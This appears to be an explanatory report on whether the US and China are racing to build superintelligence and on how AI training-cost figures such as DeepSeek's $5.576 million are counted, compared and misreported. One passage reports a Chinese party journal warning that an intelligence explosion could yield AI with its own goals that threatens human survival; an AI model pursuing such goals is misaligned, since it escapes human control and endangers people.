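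Alibaba's planned spending is less than a tenth of what the three American companies spent in 2024. The ministry's clusters are half the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. American spending has kept growing since 2024. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan cited estimates that American spending on data centers and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

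Low spending might only mean that China can't get enough good chips, as the Believer in ChinaTalk's debate says. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that they went to many small and often underused data centers. This is a good reply about the government, because a state that badly wanted AGI could have brought many of those chips together. It is weaker evidence about the companies, since DeepSeek and Moonshot couldn't take over other people's chips, and Moonshot still got close to the frontier with far less money than its American rivals had.

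Several of the works that make this case are not independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, The Wire China's essay and the study behind Transformer's investigation, and Rendall and colleagues quote him at the crucial point. He also wants the two countries to cooperate, which a real race would make harder. But Sheehan, Chan and the writers at ChinaTalk, who study Chinese policy closely, reach much the same view of what the government wants.

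### Three claims that people run together

"There is an AI race with China" can mean that companies are competing, that governments are competing, or that both governments are trying to build superintelligence first. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, separates a race among a handful of companies from one between two superpowers. The claim about superintelligence is narrower than the other two and has much less evidence.

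Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies are competing with each other. Chan says that American labs are trying to beat each other to AGI, and that this drives their spending on computing. Chinese labs are now openly pursuing some of the same goals. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

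In June, Chan summed up the Chinese attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that people there take AI very seriously but aren't fixated on AGI. That now looks out of date for the companies, since jacquesthibs has the impression that they have come to believe in AGI, though not in superintelligence.

There is also strong evidence of **competition between governments**, from both the United States and China. The United States restricts chip exports. China controls exports of many of the minerals that AI hardware needs, gives computing power its own chapter in the Five-Year Plan, and is trying to replace American chips with its own. R. David Edelman, a technology adviser in the Obama White House, told Brookings that the idea of a race is a political and economic imperative in China, while in the United States it is more of a rationalization for policies that people want anyway. If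 he is right, calling the race an American invention goes too far. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also accept that some rivalry is inevitable.

This competition is about several things at once. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", which Chan identifies as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. China does well on some of these. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went there, and VandeHei found that five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. But no country can end the contest by adopting AI first. If American factories adopt AI a year after Chinese ones, they lose a year of benefits but can still catch up.

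**A race between governments to superintelligence** would require both the American and Chinese governments to be aiming at superintelligence and hurrying to get there. The American government is at best half committed. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration also sold China chips, and companies, not the government, are building the most capable models. Sceptics emphasize that Beijing hasn't centralized computing, but the largest American clusters belong to companies too. The United States differs in that its companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing AGI.

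China's official statements in 2026 give mixed evidence of a race. In July, Xi gave his most substantial speech on AI so far, at a conference in Shanghai. He praised openness, offered to help poorer countries build up their own AI, and said that AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interprets the speech as a sign that the government sees AI as a normal technology. One of its writers, Aqib Zakaria, compared AI to the internet, which Beijing wants everywhere as long as the cybersecurity is good. A leader who expected AI to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to encourage companies to give away their best models.

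In September, after a week of warnings from American AI leaders that AI could destroy humanity, China dismissed what it called "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that month warning instead that hostile forces could use AI to manipulate public opinion and weaken the Communist Party's rule. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had also been preparing for some of the risks that worried the Americans.

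In mid-November, an article in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has its own goals and threatens human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

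The Qiushi article weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. They had said that Beijing isn't racing to superintelligence partly because it doesn't believe superintelligence is coming. If the leadership starts to believe in it, that reason disappears. The leadership might then try to get it first or seek an agreement to control it. A warning about human survival fits the second response better.

The public evidence doesn't support the claim that China's government is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't racing "in public", and a secret programme is possible. But a very large one would be hard to hide because it would need so many chips and so much electricity. ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that a change would show up as a radical concentration of resources together with a new tone in official statements. The tone has begun to change, at least in Qiushi,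 but the concentration of resources has not appeared.

### Could the story make itself true?

Some critics of the race narrative worry more that it could become true than that it is false. Rendall and colleagues write that China may not be racing now, but might feel that it has to if Americans keep saying that they are.

A simple game shows how this could happen. Suppose each government can either race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Let *p* be the chance that the other side races. Then holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is below one half.

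A government should therefore hold back if it puts the chance that China is racing at 30%, and race if it puts the chance at 70%, even if China is doing the same thing in both cases. A persuasive story is enough to change the estimate. Chinese officials can make the same calculation when they read in the opening line of the AI Action Plan that the United States is in a race for "global dominance".

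People who accept the dominance doctrine would say these numbers are wrong. If racing alone brings a decisive advantage, it might be worth 5 instead of 3, and then racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In that case the race happens with or without the story. Rendall and colleagues answer that a government in a hurry may lose control of what it builds, so even the winner could lose everything. If this risk brings the value of racing alone back below 4, holding back makes sense again for governments that trust each other enough. The disagreement about self-fulfilling prophecies is therefore largely about what the winner would get.

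There is some evidence that American talk of a race has had effects in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and one Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Chan thinks that export controls, which the race narrative helped to justify, have given Chinese policymakers a strong reason to make the country self-sufficient in chips.

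The larger prediction hasn't come true so far. China published the AI+ Initiative a month after the Action Plan and the Five-Year Plan half a year after that, and both concentrate on adoption. If Beijing turns towards superintelligence, it will be hard to tell how much the story contributed. Chinese leaders can see for themselves what the newest models do, and a model that could break into their computer systems would probably impress them more than anything an American official said. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk expects them to change course quickly if AI starts to frighten them.

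Talk of a race also hasn't stopped the two governments from negotiating. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Neither side gave much detail, so it's too early to tell whether the agreement will restrain anyone. But it gives some reason to doubt the third step in Thompson's argument, that China won't slow down no matter what the United States does.

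### Sputnik, the missile gap and the Fifth Generation

Much of the race narrative's force comes from history, especially the Cold War. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews how writers justify the Cold War comparison and finds numerous ways to challenge it. Three episodes are particularly useful here because in each one Americans had to judge how far a foreign rival had progressed.

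On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, an 84-kilogram metal ball with a radio transmitter. The rocket was a version of its new intercontinental missile, so the launch showed that the Soviets could send a warhead to the United States, or soon would be able to. Many Americans went further and concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead in science and education in general and would soon have large numbers of missiles. But an American army rocket flown in 1956 could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if its final stage had been live. The Eisenhower administration had given the job to a different programme. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for teaching science and languages.

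Zakaria and The Diplomat compared R1 to Sputnik, and the comparison fits the public reaction. Both were real achievements that surprised the public more than they should have surprised specialists, and in both cases people judged a whole country by one achievement. The comparison fails for the achievements themselves, because Sputnik was the first satellite in orbit, whereas R1 roughly matched a model OpenAI had already released. Sputnik also came from a secret state programme, while R1 came from a private company that published its methods, so Americans could use them the same week.

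After Sputnik, American officials and journalists warned of a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. They had very few sightings of actual missiles and based their estimates mainly on what Soviet factories might be able to produce. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

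Unlike those missiles, a Chinese model such as K3 can be downloaded and tested by anyone with the hardware. Experts disagree about how many months behind it is, but nobody doubts that it exists. The supposed Chinese programme to build superintelligence is much more like the missiles, because people infer it from what China could do and from what some Chinese founders say they want. As in the 1950s, some of the warnings come from companies and agencies that would benefit from a large response. That doesn't prove the warnings wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether anyone has direct evidence of such a programme.

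The missile gap is also the best historical example of the self-fulfilling worry. The Kennedy administration learned that the gap was false but continued a large build-up, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built so many of its own that by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up was probably only part of the cause, because the Soviet Union had other reasons, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

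In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. Japanese companies had already taken much of the market for memory chips, and Americans took the plan seriously. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher, and Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead in computing. American firms formed a joint research company, and the Pentagon's research agency started a programme that spent about $1 billion over the following decade. The Japanese project spent roughly $400 million and produced working prototypes, but hardly anyone wanted them because ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap.

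American officials who treated China's 2017 plan as a forecast made a similar mistake, since a government's plan describes what it hopes for, not what its engineers will achieve. The comparison doesn't extend to the companies. Japan's project depended on one unusual approach to AI that didn't work out and that the rest of the industry did not adopt. Chinese labs build their models in much the same way as American ones, and millions of people already use the results.

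## What a training-cost figure counts

In January 2025, reporters wrote that DeepSeek had built a leading model for under $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek itself, which had published it a month earlier for V3. It is probably about right for what it measures, the rental value of about 2,000 chips over two months, but developing a model costs far more than that.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

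In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek added up the hours for its three training stages and multiplied them by the assumed rent.

2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU-hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

In the training-cost figure for DeepSeek's V3, only the chip hours were measured, and the rental price was assumed. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, in which case it never received a bill for this amount. Analysts usually estimate that such chips rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

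In the sentence after the dollar figure, DeepSeek disclosed that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to see how much it matters. A less obvious omission is the computing used to develop the early R1-series model from which V3 learned part of its reasoning.

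### Do the hours make sense?

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had used far more computing than it admitted. Outsiders can check this roughly, because the computing that pre-training needs depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. For every token, each active parameter takes about six arithmetic operations, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. The research group Epoch AI did the calculation soon after R1 came out:

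6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used. At that speed, the whole job would take about 610,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported more than four times that many, so its chips ran at about 23% of their top speed.

That result is not remarkable, and Epoch AI was more puzzled by why the run had been so expensive. It attributed the cost to V3's design, a mixture of experts. The model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Because the experts sit on different chips, the chips have to exchange a lot of data.

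If DeepSeek had secretly spent ten times as many hours on this run, its chips would have operated at about 2% of their top speed, which is hard to believe of a team this good. This check depends on the number of training tokens, which only DeepSeek knows, although anyone can count the parameters in the published weights. Epoch AI considered DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable for a model of this size.

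*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) uses a more general formula to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours and calls the agreement with DeepSeek's figure "remarkably good". Some of that agreement is luck, because two of Press's choices shift the total in opposite directions. He counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation, where Epoch AI counts two, which lowers his total. He also assumes that DeepSeek did most of the training on texts of 32,000 tokens, a length it moved to only after pre-training, which raises it. His cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's because he assumes that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour.

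### The costs outside the final run

DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run went smoothly, with no need to return to an earlier saved version of the model. But developers can't know in advance which designs will work, so they also pay for many experiments to find out.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes the usual practice of testing ideas in thousands of runs on small models, mostly with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Its author, Nathan Lambert, helps build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. He guessed that the pre-training experiments for V3 had used two to four times as much computing as the final run, which would add $11 million to $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour. For Tülu 3, one of the institute's projects, his team trained about 1,000 versions before settling on a post-training method.

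Company accounts give firmer evidence. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on computing for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with their estimates of what the final runs of the companies' released models had cost. They had a similar estimate for OpenAI.

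| Company | Computing for research and development, one year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These companies therefore spent about $3.40 to $9.40 on other research computing for every dollar they spent on a final run. If DeepSeek resembled them, V3's final run would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. This is more than Lambert's estimate, partly because it also covers synthetic data, models that are never released, and ideas that may only be useful years later.

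All three percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. OpenAI's spending figures come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, and Epoch AI warns that they include a projection for the last quarter of that year.

Denain and Wu also looked for signs that followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leader what works. If so, final training runs would take up a larger share of followers' spending. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

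**Data** is the hardest cost to put a number on. DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, generating worked examples for R1. Human annotators also checked the reasoning in some examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, but DeepSeek didn't say what it paid them.

Data can also look cheap because another company paid to produce it. Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of the R1 paper that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on AI-generated text from the web, as most models have. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not used OpenAI's examples. But he thought other labs' replications had shown that the method works well enough without them, according to Scientific American's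 *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

Staff costs are easier to estimate. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Interconnects put the cost of employing them at more than $10 million a year. That is surely a minimum, since it comes to only $72,000 each. Patel and colleagues mention claims that DeepSeek offered promising candidates over $1.3 million.

The chips are the largest item. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. They started from the belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the more powerful H100s. The server cost works out to $32,000 per chip, close to the $30,000 market price that Interconnects used for an H100.

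These totals are much less certain than their precision suggests. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed model of the chip market, and for DeepSeek it published only the results. It didn't state how many years of operation the $944 million covers. Some of the 50,000 chips were H20s, a weaker type, and DeepSeek shared all of them with High-Flyer, the trading fund that created it. The only figure Patel and colleagues said they were confident in was DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history, which they put at more than $500 million.

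### "400 times higher"

A few days after SemiAnalysis published its estimates, the hardware site Wccftech used them to make the opposite mistake. Zuhair wrote in the headline of *AI Markets Were Deceived To Believe In DeepSeek’s Low Training Costs* that the costs were "actually 400 times higher" than DeepSeek had stated. He seems to have added $1.6 billion and $944 million and divided the sum by about $6 million.

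The article said the smaller number probably referred only to the final run, but its headline compared everything DeepSeek owned with that single run. V3 used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the supposed 50,000, for less than two months. The other chips were available for experiments, answering users' questions and High-Flyer's trading, and all of them could train other models afterwards.

A fairer method counts only the cost of the GPU-hours V3 used. Suppose the servers last four years and the $944 million covers running them for that time. The 50,000 chips then supply about 1.75 billion GPU-hours for $2.54 billion, or $1.45 an hour, and V3's share is about $4 million. If the $944 million covers only one year, an hour costs about $3.07 and V3's share rises to $8.6 million. If the chips were idle half the time, both results would double. Even so, the estimates that Zuhair took as proof of deception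 are compatible with DeepSeek's figure.

DeepSeek's yearly operating cost, rather than the cost of training V3 once, is the figure to compare with the billions that American labs spend in a year. Interconnects guessed that DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million a year, but acknowledged knowing little about the costs of doing business in China.

### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025. It published one in September, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, the experimental version, and for about 80 hours to train R1. The table lists these hours with those for V3, all priced at the same rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

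| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| *V3 total* | *2,788,000* | *$5,576,000* |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| *R1 total* | *147,000* | *$294,000* |
| Both | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

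The $294,000 therefore covers only turning an existing base model into a reasoning model. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.87 million, though the $10,000 for V3's own post-training could be left out because R1 starts from V3-Base. Like the V3 figure, the $294,000 omits experiments. DeepSeek says it first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, but it doesn't count those hours.

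Several news outlets presented the smaller number as the cost of the whole model. CTV News carried a report that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, "much lower than figures reported for U.S. rivals". ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* said the company "appears vindicated". Scientific American, which reprinted Nature's own news article, correctly explained that the amount was in addition to about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading still referred to a model made for $300,000.

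Patel and colleagues had argued in January that DeepSeek left the amount of computing used for R1 out of the paper because the figure would show more chips than the company's story suggested. The figure later disclosed was small, which counts against that suspicion. But nobody can work out how many chips DeepSeek owned from one job that used 512 of them.

The cost of reinforcement learning is much harder to estimate from outside than that of pre-training, as R1 showed. Epoch AI had estimated that R1's training cost about $1 million on top of V3, which was only 3.4 times the actual cost. But it had assumed, from an earlier DeepSeek project, that the model wrote 65,536 answers in each round of training, when it actually wrote 512. Over all of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote about a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed. The estimate was close only because each answer cost far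 more than expected, probably because the answers were longer and the chips less productive.

### Comparing like with like

The best American comparison for V3 is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta also published its GPU-hours. Training Llama took 30.84 million H100-hours, about 11 times V3's total, as Willison pointed out when V3 came out. At $2 an hour, Llama's training would cost about $62 million.

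Almost all of the difference comes from the models' design. Meta's model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, about an eleventh as many. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek made a real gain in efficiency, getting comparable or better results with far fewer operations.

It's less clear how much of this gain to credit to DeepSeek's inventions. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the two models also differed in their chips and several other methods. They put more trust in an older experiment, in which a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times faster than an ordinary model that used the same number of operations per token.

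OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published GPU-hours for their models, so comparisons with them are rougher. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", which would be several times the figure for V3. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost between $173 million and $792 million.

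| What is compared | Chinese developer | American developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours for the final run | V3: 2.8 million | Llama 3.1 405B: 30.8 million | 11 |
| Final run at $2 an hour | V3: $5.6 million | GPT-4.5: $173 million to $792 million | 31 to 142 |
| A year's research computing | Z.ai: $216 million | OpenAI: $5 billion | 23 |
| A year's research computing | MiniMax: $141 million | OpenAI: $5 billion | 35 |
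| One final run against a year's research computing | V3: $5.6 million | OpenAI: $5 billion | About 900 |

The last row repeats the mismatch that Amodei pointed out. The GPT-4.5 row compares the same kind of cost, but GPT-4.5 was a much larger model than V3. The row shows how much more OpenAI was willing to spend on a single run.

Chinese companies do get by on less, and the rows for research computing are the most useful for judging this. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But even MiniMax and Z.ai each spent at least 25 times V3's famous $5.6 million on research computing in a year.

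### The price of a token and the cost of a task

The price users pay per token is a poor guide to training cost. At launch, DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at almost no profit. Patel and colleagues also thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, but they credited it with a real saving from a technique that cuts the memory V3 needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%.

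The price per token also doesn't determine what a finished task costs. CAISI, the American government's testing center, measured the cost of finished tasks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. It wanted to compare V4 with an American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI then totaled the cost of running each model on the tasks that both solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

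The price lists help to explain this wide range.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the model has recently processed | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini when it reads new material, but only a fifth as much when it rereads the same material. A task that involves reading 100,000 new tokens and writing 10,000 costs about 21 cents with V4 and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If a coding agent instead reads 10,000 new tokens, rereads a million tokens of earlier material and writes 10,000, the task costs about 7 cents with V4 and 13 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. In practice, the models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, which can widen or close the gap.

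CAISI excluded the more expensive American models when it chose a reference model, so V4 looks less cheap than it would next to most American models. The method also ignores money spent on failed attempts, which a real customer pays for. But the result is a good reason to distrust any headline that simply calls a model "cheaper", because whether it is cheaper depends on the task.

Customers who run an open-weight model themselves avoid the developer's prices but still have to pay for hardware, which is a large expense for Kimi K3. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, noted that K3 undercuts its American competitors on price but needs serious equipment. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes. A customer would need about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them.

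### Fuller accounts and missing ones

In late 2025, the Allen Institute for AI published one of the most detailed cost accounts of any recent model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), including Lambert, criticized the habit of reporting a single dollar figure and used DeepSeek's $5.576 million as their example. They reported that their own 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from start to finish on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

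Counting the days a cluster is reserved includes costs that counting training hours can miss. Pre-training and the stages directly after it took about 47 days. The main part ran on half the cluster for 9.5 days and on all of it for another 35, using roughly 977,000 GPU-hours. At the speed the team reports for this model, this work should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours. About a fifth of the chip time therefore went to crashes, restarts and periods when the chips could not run at full speed.

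Post-training took about nine more days, and much of that time went to work that doesn't appear in the finished model. The team trained four versions with different settings side by side for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours testing them and confirming its choice. An unstable cluster stretched the next stage over several days. The last stage, reinforcement learning, took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. After the release, the team continued the best run for 21 days on 224 chips to make an improved version, Olmo 3.1. This extra training would add about $226,000 to the cost.

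This account is still incomplete. The institute had worked out its methods on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Ettinger and colleagues warned that new research ideas could have made the schedule much longer. The $2.75 million also leaves out salaries. The figure doesn't prove that the institute is twice as efficient as DeepSeek, because Olmo 3 is a much smaller model than V3 and was trained on well under half as much text.

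Chinese companies have released less information about their newer models. In November 2025, CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's team replied in an online question session that this was not an official number, and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it was research and experiments. The share prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai are more useful than such a figure, although they cover computing costs for a whole company rather than for one model. Z.ai's figure also excludes research run on its own hardware.

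Moonshot hasn't published the number or type of chips used to train Kimi K3, the number of tokens or the GPU-hours. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3* (2026) nevertheless describes the model as comparable with the leaders "at only a fraction of the cost", without specifying which cost. Liu reported that K3 had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's heavy spending, though analysts expected demand for computing to keep rising.

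K3's design suggests that it cost more to train than V3. It uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, nearly three times as many as V3. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, and its chips ran as efficiently, pre-training would have cost about $15 million at $2 per chip-hour. With three times as much text, it would have cost $45 million. Both amounts are guesses, because Moonshot has not published how much text it used or how efficiently its chips ran. They also exclude reinforcement learning, experiments and staff.

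## What a cheap replication shows

Jiayi Pan's group at Berkeley spent $30 on TinyZero, which buys 15 GPU-hours at the rent of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero. Both figures can be accurate, because the Berkeley group was teaching a very small model to play one game.

### TinyZero

In Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A program can check any answer instantly, so the game is a convenient way to test R1-Zero's method of rewarding right answers.

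Pan's group started from a Qwen model with about 3 billion parameters. At first it more or less guessed, but during training it began to check and revise its results. BGR, a technology site, reported that a 500-million-parameter model only guessed and stopped, one with 1.5 billion began to revise its answers, and models with 3 to 7 billion solved the puzzles more accurately and in fewer steps. The group also tried multiplication, where the model learned to split a large problem into smaller ones.

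TinyZero therefore reproduced R1-Zero's method and some of the behaviour that had made R1-Zero interesting, but not the general ability of a 671-billion-parameter model. Pan didn't claim otherwise. He hoped the project would "demystify" this kind of training.

Most of the coverage went further. The Independent opened by saying the researchers claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's "viral AI chatbot". Wilkins, in *Team Says They’ve Recreated DeepSeek’s OpenAI Killer for Literally $30*, advised readers to be skeptical of the claim, but he also gave R1-Zero's size as 3 billion parameters, which was TinyZero's size. R1-Zero is as large as R1, so the mistake hid the most important difference between the original and the copy. He ended by asking why technology companies needed $500 billion of infrastructure. BGR described more carefully what the group had copied, but still concluded that companies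 could develop "highly capable AI models" for a fraction of what they were spending, although a model that plays Countdown is no evidence for that.

Even on Countdown, the result depended heavily on the starting model. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues used TinyZero's code to train two models of about the same size in the same way (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025). Both began with low scores. After 250 rounds, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

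Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon bad approaches before the training, while Llama rarely did. When they fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before the training, it caught up with Qwen, even when all the examples reached wrong answers. Equally long examples filled with placeholder text left Llama's accuracy at 30% to 35%. The improvement seems to have come from the habits rather than from correct solutions.

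### The $450 model and the $50 model

Sky-T1 and s1 were much more capable than TinyZero, and their makers compared them directly with OpenAI's models. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. They learned by distillation, copying the written-out reasoning of a stronger model, rather than by trial and error.

To train Sky-T1, released in January 2025, a Berkeley team called NovaSky collected 17,000 worked examples. Most came from QwQ, an open Alibaba model that already reasoned about as well as o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. The team discarded QwQ's wrong answers and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to reformat the rest. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, training took 19 hours on eight H100 chips, or about $450 at a cloud company's prices.

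*s1* (2025) trained a model on only 1,000 examples, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. During testing, whenever the model was about to stop reasoning too early, a program blocked the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often made the model check its answer again.

The table shows percentage scores on two mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Where there are two figures, the first comes from NovaSky and the second from the s1 paper.

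| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | 16.7 / 26.7 | 76.2 / 84.0 | 45.5 / 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 40.0 / 44.6 | 81.4 / 85.5 | 75.2 / 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Both copies improved a lot on their starting model, and in mathematics they did as well as o1-preview or better. But the AIME 2024 mathematics test has only 30 questions. In NovaSky's table, Sky-T1 beat o1-preview by one question, and the two teams' scores for the same starting model differ by three questions. In science, both copies were well behind o1-preview.

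NovaSky's title, "Train your own O1 preview model within $450", leaves out the science result, although the post includes it. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) then reported that Sky-T1 "outshines competitors like OpenAI's o1". NovaSky had compared Sky-T1 with the weaker o1-preview, not with o1, which scored about 30 points higher than Sky-T1 on AIME.

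News reports called s1 a $50 model, while Willison, in *S1*, put the cost at $6. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would be about $14. These differences hardly matter, because all three figures leave out nearly all of the work. The team had Gemini reason through about 59,000 questions before choosing the best 1,000. To check whether the selection had hurt performance, they also trained a model on all 59,000, which took 394 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as many as the run on 1,000. NovaSky's $450 likewise excludes the cost of generating the examples and of earlier attempts. Neither the s1 figures nor NovaSky's include the cost of the starting model.

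### Why copying costs less than discovering

A company copying a result already knows it is possible. Suppose a company has many ideas for improving a model, one in ten works, and each costs $1 million to try. On average it will spend $10 million to find one that works. A competitor that knows which idea worked can spend $1 million. Even a rough hint can save most of the money. OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, but its release of o1-preview in September 2024 showed that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile.

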